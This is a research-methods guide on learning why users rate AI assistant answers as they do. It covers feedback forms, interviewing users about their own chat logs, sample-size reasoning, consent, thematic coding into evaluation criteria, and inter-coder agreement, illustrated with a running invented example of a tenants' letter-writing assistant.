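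In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users for half an hour each to learn why people explain so little when they give feedback. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had rarely used an assistant for long tasks. The study covered feedback that users typed to the assistant to get a better answer, not votes sent to the company.

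Ten of the 16 users said the assistant lost track of the original goal, the breakdown they described most often. Others described invented facts and sources, instructions followed too literally, and an assistant that agreed with them when they were wrong. Many responded by sending the request again with little or no explanation. If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another assistant or finished the job themselves. The inexperienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could correct the assistant, and one remarked that ChatGPT "never asked me to".

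The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback, each with a failure by the assistant and a matching response from the user:

- Common ground: the assistant drifts away from the goal, and the user abandons the conversation, losing whatever context they had built up.
- Verifiability: the assistant makes unsupported claims, and the user, short of time, doesn't check them.
- Communication: the assistant doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the fault into words.
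- Informativeness: the assistant does too little or too much, and the user replies with something like "try again", which contains too little information to correct it.

These barriers correspond to four rules of cooperative conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice, which the researchers used to sort the interviews. Another framework might have divided the complaints differently, but the complaints themselves depend less on the choice of framework. Two of the barriers also apply to feedback forms. A user who hasn't checked the date on her letter can't tick "inaccurate". Several people said they knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it, so a bigger comment box wouldn't have helped them. An interviewer could show them two versions of the letter and ask which is better and where they differ.

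### Helping users give better feedback

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program based on GPT-4o that looks like ChatGPT but has extra tools for feedback. Users can highlight a passage in green or red and attach a comment. If a complaint is vague, they can open a panel called a huddle and answer short questions from the model about it. Other tools suggest improvements to a message before the user sends it, explain how the model interpreted the feedback, compare two answers side by side, undo a step, and store instructions for reuse.

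Twenty people each wrote two documents, such as a fellowship application or a plan to improve their neighbourhood. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order, and spent at least 20 minutes with each. The researchers labelled every message in which a user tried to correct or guide the assistant. A second person checked a fifth of the labels and agreed with nearly all of them.

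| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback with clear wording | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Users' rating of their own productivity (out of 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Users' rating of the finished text (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

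Only the gains in referring to the goal, specificity and length were statistically significant. Some of the extra length may be the assistant's text, because FeedbackGPT added each highlighted passage to the message along with the user's comment, and the character count may include those passages.

The users felt that FeedbackGPT made it easier to express themselves, yet they still sent messages such as "Need one more version". Nine of the 20 felt that they still carried the burden of providing the right feedback. Nobody graded the documents independently, so the study shows that people gave better feedback but not that they produced better work. It also tested all the tools together, so it is hard to say which of them helped.

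Two of the tools would be easy to borrow for a feedback form. A highlight lets the tenant mark the sentence with the threat, even if she can't say what is wrong with it. A single question in the chat after a thumbs down, such as "Which part should I change?", draws out some of the same details as the huddle. One participant said the huddle was "basically prompting me for details", which is also what an interviewer's probes do (and some companies now have AI systems conduct whole interviews). But a question after every vote would soon annoy users. Microsoft warns designers about badly timed requests and suggests asking different groups of users in rotation.

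### Rules for a form

The following rules draw on the eBay study and on survey practice, which conflict in places.

- Take the list of reasons from interviews or open comments, in the users' own words, and leave out internal jargon.
- Name the thing the user is judging. "Share feedback on this letter" is clearer than "How'd we do?"
- Offer six to eight short reasons plus "Other", after a thumbs up as well as a thumbs down. Pew Research Center normally prefers four or five at most, but mainly because people have trouble keeping more in mind, which is less of a problem when the list stays on the screen.
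- State that users may choose several reasons, and don't treat an unticked reason as a denial. Pew Research Center generally avoids lists of this kind because a separate answer on each item tends to be more accurate, but eight separate questions would be too many after a click.
- Shuffle the reasons, keeping "Other" at the end. Frik and colleagues recommend putting the most popular ones first, which is convenient for users but distorts the count, because people filling in a form by themselves tend to choose items near the top.
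- Give everyone a comment box several lines high, whichever reasons they tick, and label it "additional comments".
- Make everything after the vote optional. A user who thinks she has to explain herself may leave without voting.
- Provide a separate "Report a problem" link for serious faults, and read those reports together with the votes.
- Don't compare results from before and after a change to the list. If "too long" becomes an option, complaints about length will probably rise even if the answers are no longer than before.

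### Inviting voters to an interview

A form is also a convenient place to find people to interview. Some of the eBay users were happy for the company to contact them with questions, and a few assumed that the switch for including their user ID with the feedback was there for this purpose. But companies seldom follow up. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, only 11% of the comment writers said they had heard back from OpenAI, though most of those were satisfied with the response.

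The interview invitation should be a separate box for the user to tick, such as "May a researcher contact you about this answer?" Beside it, the company should state how long the interview takes, what it pays, and that the researcher will read the conversation. The thank-you message shouldn't promise a personal reply, since most people won't get one. The box should appear after both thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, whatever reason the user ticks, because somebody who ticked "tone" may have meant the legal threat.

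Only a few users need to accept an interview invitation. Suppose an assistant gives 50,000 answers a week and users vote on 0.6% of them, or 300 answers. If each vote comes from a different person, one voter in 20 agrees to talk, and half of those turn up, the company gets seven or eight interviews, enough for a typical round. The researcher should call within a few days, while the user still remembers what she was trying to do, and have her conversation with the assistant ready for them to look at together. These interviews include only voters who were willing to talk, so the company needs another way to reach users who never vote.

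## Choosing participants and interviewing them about their own conversations

Before inviting anyone to an interview, a team should write down the decision it has to make. The company behind the tenants' assistant might write, "Next quarter we can train the assistant to write shorter letters or to stop adding things that tenants didn't ask for. Which should we do first?" An aim like "find out what users think of the assistant" doesn't name a decision, and a study with that aim tends to produce opinions that nobody acts on.

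The research questions follow from the decision. What do tenants do with a letter between reading it and sending it? Which parts do they cut or rewrite, and why? When they give up on a letter, how do they finish the job? Leaving length and unwanted additions out of these questions means that a more important problem can still come up.

The team should also note which findings would change its mind, and drop any question it can't answer with interviews, such as how many tenants dislike long letters or whether the letters help tenants get their deposits back.

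### Whom to invite

Thumbs-down voters are the easiest people to find and usually have plenty to say, but a team that interviews only them has nothing to compare their complaints with. Suppose eight tenants who voted thumbs down all say that their letters sounded formal. The team might conclude that formality caused the thumbs-down votes, even though tenants who voted thumbs up found their letters just as formal and didn't mind.

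Fixing a complaint can also remove something other users like. In Hong and colleagues' data, excessive length was the most common main reason for negative feedback, while depth of knowledge was among the most common for positive feedback. If the company halves the length of its letters, it may cut the paragraph about the lease that other tenants found most useful.

Thumbs-down voters have usually noticed a fault, too. A tenant who posted a letter with the wrong date in it may have given it a thumbs up, and most dissatisfied users don't vote at all. A balanced study therefore needs people from at least four groups:

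| Group | How to reach them | What they can add |
|---|---|---|
| Voted thumbs down | Invitation on the feedback form | Faults they noticed |
| Voted thumbs up | Invitation on the feedback form | What a change mustn't spoil, and faults they missed |
| Use the assistant but never vote | Email to a random selection of active accounts | Ordinary use, and what people put up with |
| Stopped using it | Email to accounts that have been idle for two months | Faults bad enough to drive people away |

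Some people in the last group will have left happy. A tenant who got her deposit back has no more letters to write.

Each group should include novices and experts, where expertise can mean experience with assistants or knowledge of the subject. Someone who uses assistants every day knows how to correct a bad answer, whereas the inexperienced users in Sharma and colleagues' interviews often gave up. Someone who knows housing law will spot a false legal claim that a first-time renter believes. With twelve places, the company could choose three people from each group, including at least one novice and one expert per group.

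A short screening survey helps to get this mix. Frik and colleagues sent one to a panel of eBay users, removed people who failed its attention checks and chose a varied group from the rest. Even so, the youngest of their 13 participants was 36, and seven had used eBay for more than 15 years. People who join a company's research panel are probably more loyal than most users, which is a reason to invite some people from outside the panel. The survey should ask what people have done ("Which of these have you used in the past month?") without hinting at what the team hopes to hear.

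Researchers outside the company can't search its logs for people who rated responses, but they can ask users to export and share their own data. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right under European data protection law to request a copy of their ChatGPT data, then donated their conversations to the researchers. The export included a list of the responses each person had rated, and participants could choose whether to share it. With that list, an outside researcher can see who rated responses and find the exact answers to ask about.

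### How many people to interview

Suppose that a share *p* of users have run into a particular problem. The chance that one randomly chosen user hasn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of *n* users has is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of meeting the problem at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects a fifth of users, a team that interviews twelve has a 93% chance (1 − 0.8¹²) of encountering it at least once. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, publishes a long table of these values, and the shorter table below uses the same formula.

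| Interviews | Problem affects 1% of users | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 8 | 8% | 34% | 57% | 83% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% | 72% | 93% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 88% | 99% |

Small studies usually find common problems but often miss rare ones. To have a 90% chance of encountering a problem at least once, a team needs 11 interviews if the problem affects one user in five, 22 if it affects one in ten, and 45 if it affects one in twenty.

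The formula is optimistic. The 93% is the chance of meeting one particular problem. If there are five such problems, each affecting a different random fifth of users, the chance of meeting all five in twelve interviews is only about 70%. The formula also assumes that the team picks users at random. If the assistant garbles letters only for tenants who write to it in Polish, and the team interviews none of them, it can't discover the problem from its interviews.

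Participants who have had a problem also have to mention it. If the interviewer gets only half of them to do so, the chance of finding a problem that affects 20% of users drops from 93% to 72%, the same as for a problem that affects 10%. Quirk's, a market research magazine, applies the formula to interviews and warns that the outcome depends heavily on how well researchers design and carry out the study.

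The chance of finding a problem has to be calculated separately for small groups within the sample. If a problem affects a fifth of the people who stopped using the assistant, three interviews with such people have only a 49% chance of including someone who had it. If the company mainly wants to know why tenants stop using the assistant, it should interview more tenants who stopped and fewer of the others.

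### When to stop

Many researchers keep interviewing until saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new, rather than fixing the number of interviews in advance. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 23 articles that tested how soon this happens. Studies that used real interviews generally reached saturation after 9 to 17 of them, though most of these studies had similar participants and a narrow research aim.

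The number of interviews needed depends on whether the goal is to identify the issues or to understand them fully. In one study in the review, researchers found 91% of the codes, the short labels they put on passages of a transcript, within nine interviews, but needed 16 to 24 to understand the issues fully. With the tenants, the label "cold" may appear in the second interview, but it may take many more to learn that some tenants want a cold letter while others need to stay on good terms with the landlord.

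Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an appropriate sample size for qualitative interviews*, looked at five health studies with 30 to 70 online interviews each. These studies came close to saturation after 15 to 23 interviews but reached it fully only after 30 to 67, which was 91% to 100% of the interviews planned. Because new codes appeared almost until the interviews ended, larger studies would probably have found more.

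In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to the idea of saturation, at least for research that relies on interpretation. They argue that researchers create codes by interpreting what people said rather than finding them in the transcripts, so the point at which nothing new appears depends on how closely the researchers read. A team that separates cold, pushy and grovelling letters will need more interviews to reach that point than a team that uses one broad label for tone. They conclude that nobody can settle the number of interviews entirely in advance.

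A team with a budget has to decide how many people to interview. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one workable rule, which is to analyse about ten interviews and then stop once three more in a row produce no new theme. A team with a decision to make can loosen this rule and stop when three in a row contain nothing that would change the decision.

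The rule works only if the team reads its transcripts while interviews are still under way. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, began doing this at the eleventh of its 19 interviews, so that early findings could inform later interviews. Keeping a log of what each interview added also helps. Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research*, print a sample log of 20 interviews in which new categories appear only in the first five.

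The team can't use the formula or saturation to estimate what percentage of all users share a complaint. If three of twelve tenants complain about unrequested legal threats, that doesn't show that 25% of users would. Even in a random sample, three out of twelve is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 5% to 57%. This sample isn't random, because the company deliberately gave half the places to voters, who are a tiny minority of users. A tenant who didn't mention threats may also dislike them. The team can report that both voters and non-voters made the complaint, then add it to the feedback form to count how often it comes up.

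### Permission to use the chat log

A participant's conversation with an assistant may contain her income, her health problems and her landlord's name. She should therefore decide separately whether the researcher may read it, record the interview, and quote from either. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study about memory in AI companions, gave participants in its second round three sensible choices: allow analysis and quotation, allow analysis only, or have their material left out. They could still withdraw before publication. It's best to confirm these choices after the interview, when participants know what they have said.

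The researcher must also tell participants what can't be undone. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned people who donated their ChatGPT histories that the researchers couldn't delete them later on request, because they would keep no link between a person and her data. This protects privacy but removes the right to withdraw. An interviewer who discusses the log with its owner needs the link for a while, so the form should say when the team will destroy the link and that she can withdraw until then.

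Participants can remove private details from their conversations before sharing them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) had a chatbot interview people about using AI for job interviews, then let some of them edit the transcript, either freely or with an AI tool that highlighted personal information. The researchers also asked this group for the unedited version, and everyone agreed to share it. They may have had little to hide, or found it hard to refuse a second request.

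A tenant interviewed about a letter can replace names and addresses with words like "landlord". But the researcher should choose the conversation, by asking for the one she voted on or her most recent one, because people who choose for themselves may pick one that makes them look good.

### Replaying the conversation

The interviewer should ask what the participant wanted before asking what she thought of the answer. Good opening questions are "What was going on when you opened the assistant?" and "What did you hope to end up with?" If the participant gives her verdict first, she may later describe her goal in a way that justifies it.

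The interview guide in *Collective Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots for people recovering from eating disorders, follows this order, starting with why people used the chatbot and what they expected, then moving to whether it met those expectations. But participants answered after ten days of use, which may have changed how they remembered their expectations. The tenant's first message is a useful check on her memory, because she wrote it before she saw any answer.

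Next, the interviewer and participant go through the conversation together. *Reactive Writers* used a recording of each person's writing session, which the interviewer could play, pause and skip through while asking about particular moments. *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI support in meetings, adapted a similar method, video-stimulated recall, from educational research. Watching the replay reminds people of the situation and what they were thinking at the time.

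Few companies record their users' screens, but a chat log works nearly as well if the interviewer reveals it one message at a time, so that participants don't judge early answers by what happened later. At each answer, the interviewer asks what the participant looked at first and what she did next. The log leaves out whatever happened in other windows, so if a tenant used the assistant to draft a letter, for example, it helps to ask her to bring the version she sent. The interviewer can then ask about each difference between that letter and the assistant's draft.

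Most of the useful detail comes from probes, the follow-up questions that ask for a reason, an example or a meaning:

- "Can you show me where?"
- "What do you mean by 'cold'?"
- "What did you do when you saw that?"
- "Cold compared with what?"
- "What would have happened if you'd sent it like that?"

Butterfield and colleagues have a good rule for when to keep probing. Their interview guide has a space beside each helping or hindering factor for what it means, why it mattered and an example. If a participant says only that "it helped that my colleagues were supportive", they don't count it until the participant has given an example or explained why it mattered. Interviewers should probe "The assistant is really useful" in the same way.

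If there's time, the interview can end with a new task that the tenant really has to do. The interviewer should let her type in silence and ask her to think aloud only when she reads the answer, because talking while she types could make her prompts better than usual. Her first reactions show what she notices without help, including whether she checks the date.

### Three ways to draw out criteria

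Many people can say they liked an answer but struggle to say what was good about it. The following techniques help, and an hour-long interview leaves time for one or two of them after the replay.

The critical incident technique collects specific occasions when something went especially well or badly. It grew out of the selection of American aircrew in the Second World War, and Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, gave it its name. *Sample Questions for Critical Incidents Technique Study* is a short list for asking customers about a company's employees, and the questions need little change for an assistant:

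- "Think of a time when the assistant was particularly helpful. When was it?"
- "What led up to it?"
- "What exactly did you ask, and what did you get?"
- "What happened that made it feel helpful?"

The interviewer then asks about a time when the assistant was particularly unhelpful. Butterfield and colleagues add a question about what would have helped but wasn't available, which can bring up features that nobody has built. The technique is quick and gives the team real cases, but people remember dramatic failures better than small, frequent ones. For example, a tenant who deletes the same pompous opening line from every letter may never mention it.

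Comparing answers in threes comes from the repertory grid, which the American psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955 to study how people see the world. The interviewer puts three letters in front of the tenant and asks, "Which two are alike, in a way that makes them different from the third?" She might reply that two of them put words in her mouth. He then asks, "And what's the opposite of that?" If she answers "it sticks to what I told it", the interviewer has both ends of a criterion in her own words. He swaps in another letter and asks again, until she starts repeating herself.

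To complete the grid, the tenant scores every letter on every criterion and says how willing she would be to send it. Here is an invented example, with scores from 1 to 5:

| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C | Letter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to what I told it | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Short | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Sounds friendly | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Would send it | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The more closely a letter sticks to what she said, the more willing she is to send it, and she likes the shortest letters least. Four letters and one tenant prove very little, but the grid gives the interviewer something to ask about, particularly if she began by complaining about length. The main drawbacks are that the comparisons take time to prepare and some people find them artificial.

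In laddering, the interviewer takes a feature the person has mentioned and asks repeatedly why it matters. Suppose the tenant says she wants the letter on one page. The interviewer asks why, and she says her landlord won't read a second page. When asked what happens if he doesn't, she says he'll miss the deadline for returning her deposit, then claim she never gave him one. So she cares less about the page count than about whether he sees the deadline, and a two-page letter with the date in its first line might suit her better than a single crowded page.

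The interviewer can also go down the ladder, from a vague quality to the feature behind it, by asking "What in the letter makes it sound professional?" Three or four steps are usually enough. After that, people tend to get irritated or give very general answers, such as that they want a quiet life.

### From "it was wrong" to a criterion

In this invented exchange, a tenant has given a letter a thumbs down and written "it was wrong" in the comment box. The interviewer has the letter on the screen and asks her to point out what was wrong. She points to the last paragraph and says, "This bit, about taking him to court."

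He asks what was wrong with the letter. "Well, it's not wrong, exactly. I suppose I could take him to court. I just never said I would." He asks what she had wanted it to do. "Get him to answer me. I still need a reference from him for the next flat."

The interviewer asks, "What did you do when you saw that paragraph?" The participant says she deleted it, then reread the whole letter in case there was anything else she hadn't asked for.

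The interviewer now has a possible rule, that the assistant shouldn't add anything, and he looks for a counterexample. "It also asks him to reply by the 14th. You hadn't mentioned a date. How did you feel about that?" She says she kept the date: "That was useful. I'd have put that in if I'd thought of it."

So she doesn't object to additions in general. He tries again: "Would it be right to say that it can suggest things, but it shouldn't threaten him on your behalf unless you've asked it to?" She agrees, then corrects him. "Or promise him anything. It once offered to let him keep half the deposit."

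The criterion is now that the letter makes no threat, offer or promise that the user didn't request. Somebody who has never met the tenant could check this by reading her request and the letter. If the developers had seen only her comment, they would have looked for a factual mistake. One tenant's criterion may not matter to anybody else, so the team still has to compare it with the other transcripts when coding them.

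### Leading questions and politeness

If the interviewer had asked, "Was the tone too aggressive?", the tenant might well have said yes, and the team would have recorded a complaint about tone. Leading questions are easy to spot in a transcript because the interviewer uses the important word first and the participant only repeats or accepts it. Interviewers can avoid this by asking open questions and saving suggestions until the participant has run out of things to say. This interviewer made a suggestion near the end, but by then the tenant had described the problem herself and felt free to correct him. When reading the transcripts, the team should mark each criterion as volunteered or prompted and give less weight to the prompted ones.

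People also give favorable answers to please the researcher. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in *Yours is Better!* (2012) with 450 men in Bangalore, who were either students at an elite university or motor rickshaw drivers. In one experiment, 200 of the men watched the same music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player and asked which video looked better, if either. Of the 200 men, 103 chose the video on her phone, 41 chose the other, and 56 saw no difference.

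The researchers then made one of the videos visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. They interviewed three groups of 50 drivers:

| What the drivers heard | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither video was the interviewer's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| The worse one was the local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| The worse one was the foreign interviewer's (with a translator) | 27 | 19 | 4 |

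Students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred the worse video still rose from 1 in 50 to 10 in 50 when the foreign interviewer presented it as hers. The study can't separate the effects of the foreigner's higher status and the translator on the larger shift among drivers. The interviews lasted only two or three minutes, which left little time for probing. Still, an interviewer who says she is on the team that built the assistant invites the same kind of favorable answer.

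In a transcript, politeness often looks like praise without an example, often addressed to the interviewer ("you've done a great job"), or criticism that the person immediately takes back ("but that's probably just me"). Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the product and ask for facts more than opinions. Politeness is less likely to affect an answer about whether someone sent the letter than about whether they liked it. The interviewer should be someone who didn't build the assistant, and should say so at the start. They shouldn't add that the company wants to hear about the assistant's faults, since that would push people toward criticism.

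Ratings given during an interview are especially suspect. For *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,206 sessions in which people chatted with an AI model and then answered questions about it. Participants rated the models 4.58 out of 5 on average, but when a language model scored their general comments from 1 (bad) to 3 (good), the average was 1.97, or mediocre. The interviewer was an AI, so politeness to a human can't explain the gap. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a team that had asked only for ratings would have missed the participants' reservations.

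### Faulty memory and invented reasons

People remember the gist of their conversations with an assistant and fill in the rest. Words like "usually" and "always" in an interview transcript are warning signs of this, as are stories without a particular day or task. A tenant may say that the assistant always gets dates wrong when her log shows one wrong date in nine letters. The interviewer shouldn't use the log to contradict her, because the one mistake may have delayed her by a week and is worth hearing about. He can ask about the most recent letter and open it with her. He should also ask when she noticed the mistake. If the landlord pointed it out two weeks later, it can't have affected the thumbs up she gave on the day of the conversation.

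A replay doesn't help if the person never knew her reasons. In their classic paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with whatever reason seems plausible, and can't tell that they are doing so. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

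The men in Bangalore did something similar. One student said the interviewer's video had a better frame rate, though the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants sincerely believed what they said, so a detailed and confident explanation may still be wrong.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to at the moment, and make mistakes mostly when they have to reconstruct or explain it afterwards. This favours having participants think aloud, and asking them "What did you notice?" rather than "Why did you vote thumbs down?"

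Reasons that participants invent are hard to spot in a transcript because they can sound like the best interview answers. A reason may be invented if it applies equally well to a response the participant liked. If a tenant says she rejected the assistant's letter because it was too long, but she happily sent a longer one last month, the interviewer should show her both and ask about the difference.

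The interviewer can also test the participant's reason for rejecting the letter. Before the interview, he prepares two new versions, a shorter one that keeps the threat and a full-length one without it. He shows her both without labels, in random order, and asks which she would send. If she complained about length but picks the long one, the threat probably influenced her vote more than she realized.

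## Turning interview transcripts into evaluation criteria

Twelve hour-long interviews fill roughly 300 pages of transcript, which few developers will read. The company behind the tenants' assistant needs a short list of criteria that someone who wasn't at the interviews can use to judge a letter. To produce this list, researchers label passages with codes, group the codes into themes (patterns that several codes share) and rewrite the themes as criteria.

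Six invented excerpts, each from a different tenant, are enough to show the steps:

| Tenant | What the tenant said | First codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It says I'll take him to court. I never said I would." | Unrequested threat |
| 2 | "It told him he could keep the cleaning money. I nearly sent that." | Unrequested concession; almost missed it |
| 3 | "It gave him a date to reply by. I wouldn't have thought of that, and he did reply." | Useful deadline |
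| 4 | "The move-in date was wrong. I hadn't given it one, so it made one up." | Invented fact |
| 5 | "I check every figure against the lease now, so I'm not saving much time." | Checking takes time |
| 6 | "He won't read past the first paragraph, and the deposit's on page two." | Main point comes late |

### From codes to a codebook

First codes should stay close to what the person said, and a passage can have more than one. The team should read every transcript before coding any of them, and code the dull ones as carefully as the court case, which is the most dramatic. A checklist in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* warns against building themes from a few vivid examples.

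Next, the team merges codes that describe the same thing. "Unrequested threat" and "unrequested concession" become "commits the tenant", because both letters committed the tenant to something she hadn't agreed to, even though one was too harsh and the other too soft. "Almost missed it" and "checking takes time" become "tenant has to catch mistakes".

The team writes the merged codes into a codebook. Braun and Clarke, in *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, list what an entry usually contains: a label, a definition, instructions for recognizing the code (including what to leave out) and examples. One entry might be:

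- **Label:** commits the tenant.
- **Definition:** the tenant describes a letter that threatens, offers or promises something on her behalf without her asking.
- **Leave out:** deadlines and requests addressed to the landlord, and complaints that the letter merely sounded rude.
- **Example:** "It told him he could keep the cleaning money."

The exclusion for deadlines comes from tenant 3, who was glad to have the reply date. Without this exclusion, a second coder might well count the date as another unrequested addition.

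### From themes to criteria

The five remaining codes fit into two themes. "Commits the tenant", "invented fact" and "tenant has to catch mistakes" all concern a letter that goes out under the tenant's name and leaves her to deal with the consequences. The team could call this theme "I have to answer for what it writes". "Useful deadline" and "main point comes late" fit the second theme, "it has to get him to act".

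Grouping the threat, the concession and the deadline under "things the assistant added" would produce what the University of Auckland calls a domain summary, a set of passages that share a topic but not a meaning. A developer who read that heading might stop the assistant from adding anything, and tenant 3 would lose her deadline.

A theme can produce more than one criterion. A letter can get every fact right and still threaten legal action, so the first theme needs two:

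| Criterion | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| No unrequested commitments | Every threat, offer or promise on the tenant's behalf appears in her request | The letter threatens, offers or promises something she didn't mention |
| No invented facts | Every date and sum comes from the tenant, with a marked gap where one is missing | The letter contains a date or sum she never supplied, or changes one she did |
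| The landlord can see what to do | The first paragraph states what he must do and by when | The request or the deadline comes later, or is missing |

The team inferred that marked gaps would spare tenant 5 some checking, but nobody in the excerpts asked for them, so the team should try the idea on a few tenants before relying on it. It should also go back through the transcripts for people who don't fit the criteria. If a tenant wanted the assistant to bargain for her, for example, the first criterion would need an exception.

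### Interpretation or agreement

Another team might have put the invented date in a separate theme about accuracy, or coded the cleaning money as "too soft on the landlord". Researchers disagree about whether such differences are a problem.

Braun and Clarke think researchers shouldn't measure agreement between coders, for much the same reason that they object to saturation. In their method, reflexive thematic analysis, the analyst uses her own knowledge and perspective to interpret the interviews, and her codes change as she reads. They give two reasons for not measuring agreement in the University of Auckland answers. Two coders who agree may only have learned to label in the same way, and a codebook that everyone can apply in the same way often has rather superficial codes. They do welcome a second reader who points out what the first one overlooked or took for granted.

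Other researchers write the codebook early, have two or more people apply it independently, and calculate how well they agree. Braun and Clarke call this the coding reliability approach. Its supporters want findings that don't depend on who did the coding. The benefits listed in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) include coding that is more systematic and easier to communicate.

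McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, note that disagreements between coders can expose vague definitions and overlapping codes. They recommend measuring agreement when several people share the coding, when a team applies an existing codebook, or when it plans to report numbers. They advise against measuring it while the codes are still developing, and warn that pushing for agreement can exclude minority perspectives. Only about one in nine qualitative papers in their sample from two human–computer interaction conferences between 2016 and 2018 reported an agreement statistic.

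Applied research teams with tight deadlines often take a middle course, using a codebook to divide up the transcripts but not calculating agreement between coders.

For an evaluation, it makes sense to interpret the transcripts first and measure agreement later. An agreement statistic wouldn't have helped the team see what the threat and the concession had in common, because two coders could agree perfectly that one was a threat and the other a concession. But raters applying "no unrequested commitments" to thousands of letters must all apply it the same way, or a difference between two versions of the assistant may only be a difference between raters. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* warns that a team which uses these statistics only to show that its own members agree risks "creating the illusion of rigor".

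### Cohen's kappa

The most common measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two people each read the same 100 excerpts and decide whether "commits the tenant" applies:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| First coder: no | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

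They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 excerpts, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen even if they labelled at random. The first coder says yes 42% of the time and the second 38%, so by chance they would both say yes on 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.16 of the excerpts and both say no on 0.58 × 0.62 = 0.36. The expected agreement is therefore 0.52. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders achieved:

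kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Whether 0.58 is good enough is a matter of convention. It counts as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, the most widely cited, while UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) calls the same range "fair". McDonald and colleagues note that Landis and Koch described their own divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

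The 20 disagreements are more useful than the label. If most of the 12 excerpts that only the first coder marked are about deadlines, either she overlooked the exclusion or it is badly worded. The team can fix the wording and test it on new excerpts. The team has to calculate kappa from labels the coders chose before discussing them, since two people who have talked through every case will naturally agree.

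When a code is rare, kappa can be low even if the coders agree on most excerpts. Suppose two coders read 100 excerpts. Both say no to 92 and yes to one, only the first says yes to four, and only the second says yes to three. They agree 93% of the time, but they would agree about 91% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.19. Most of their agreement is on easy cases where the code doesn't apply, which hardly shows that they can recognize it when it does. The remedy is to test rare codes on a set of excerpts that contains plenty of likely cases.

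### Why the number of mentions isn't importance

Counting how often a code appears in the transcripts doesn't show how much it matters to tenants. If nine of the twelve tenants mention length and only two mention unrequested commitments, the others may still care about commitments. Partly for that reason, the University of Auckland generally advises against reporting such counts.

People also tend to mention what has gone wrong and take for granted what works. Tenants rarely praise the assistant for addressing a letter to the right landlord, but they would stop using it if it got this wrong. A fault that few people encounter can also do the most damage. For example, a threat of court action in a letter could lead a landlord to refuse the tenant a reference.

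So "important" can mean that a criterion has a large effect on satisfaction, or that failing it does serious harm. A survey can help measure the effect on satisfaction, but to judge harm, the team has to look at what happens to people after the letter arrives.

### Testing importance with a survey

For the survey, the team turns each criterion into a statement that tenants rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) soon after they receive a letter:

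- "The letter didn't commit me to anything I hadn't asked for."
- "The facts in the letter were right."
- "My landlord will see at once what I want him to do."
- "The letter was the right length."
- "Overall, I'm satisfied with this letter."

With ratings from several hundred tenants, the team can calculate how closely each criterion correlates with overall satisfaction. But the criteria also correlate with one another, as they did in Hong and Potteiger's customer-service conversations. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 people's ratings of everything from fairness to trust in the model were strongly correlated. Ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness also correlate in research on news, where people who like an article rate it highly on all three.

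The usual tool for separating criteria is regression, which estimates how much satisfaction changes with one criterion while the others stay the same. For two criteria measured on a common scale, the weight of the first is:

weight = (r1 − r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

Here *r1* and *r2* are the correlations of the two criteria with satisfaction, and *r12* is their correlation with each other. Suppose that "no unrequested commitments" correlates with satisfaction at 0.60, that "no invented facts" does so at 0.55, and that the two correlate with each other at 0.80. The weights are then 0.44 and 0.19, so the first criterion seems to matter more than twice as much as the second. But with 300 respondents, the gap between 0.60 and 0.55 could easily be due to chance. If the two criteria had correlated at only 0.20, the weights would have been 0.51 and 0.45.

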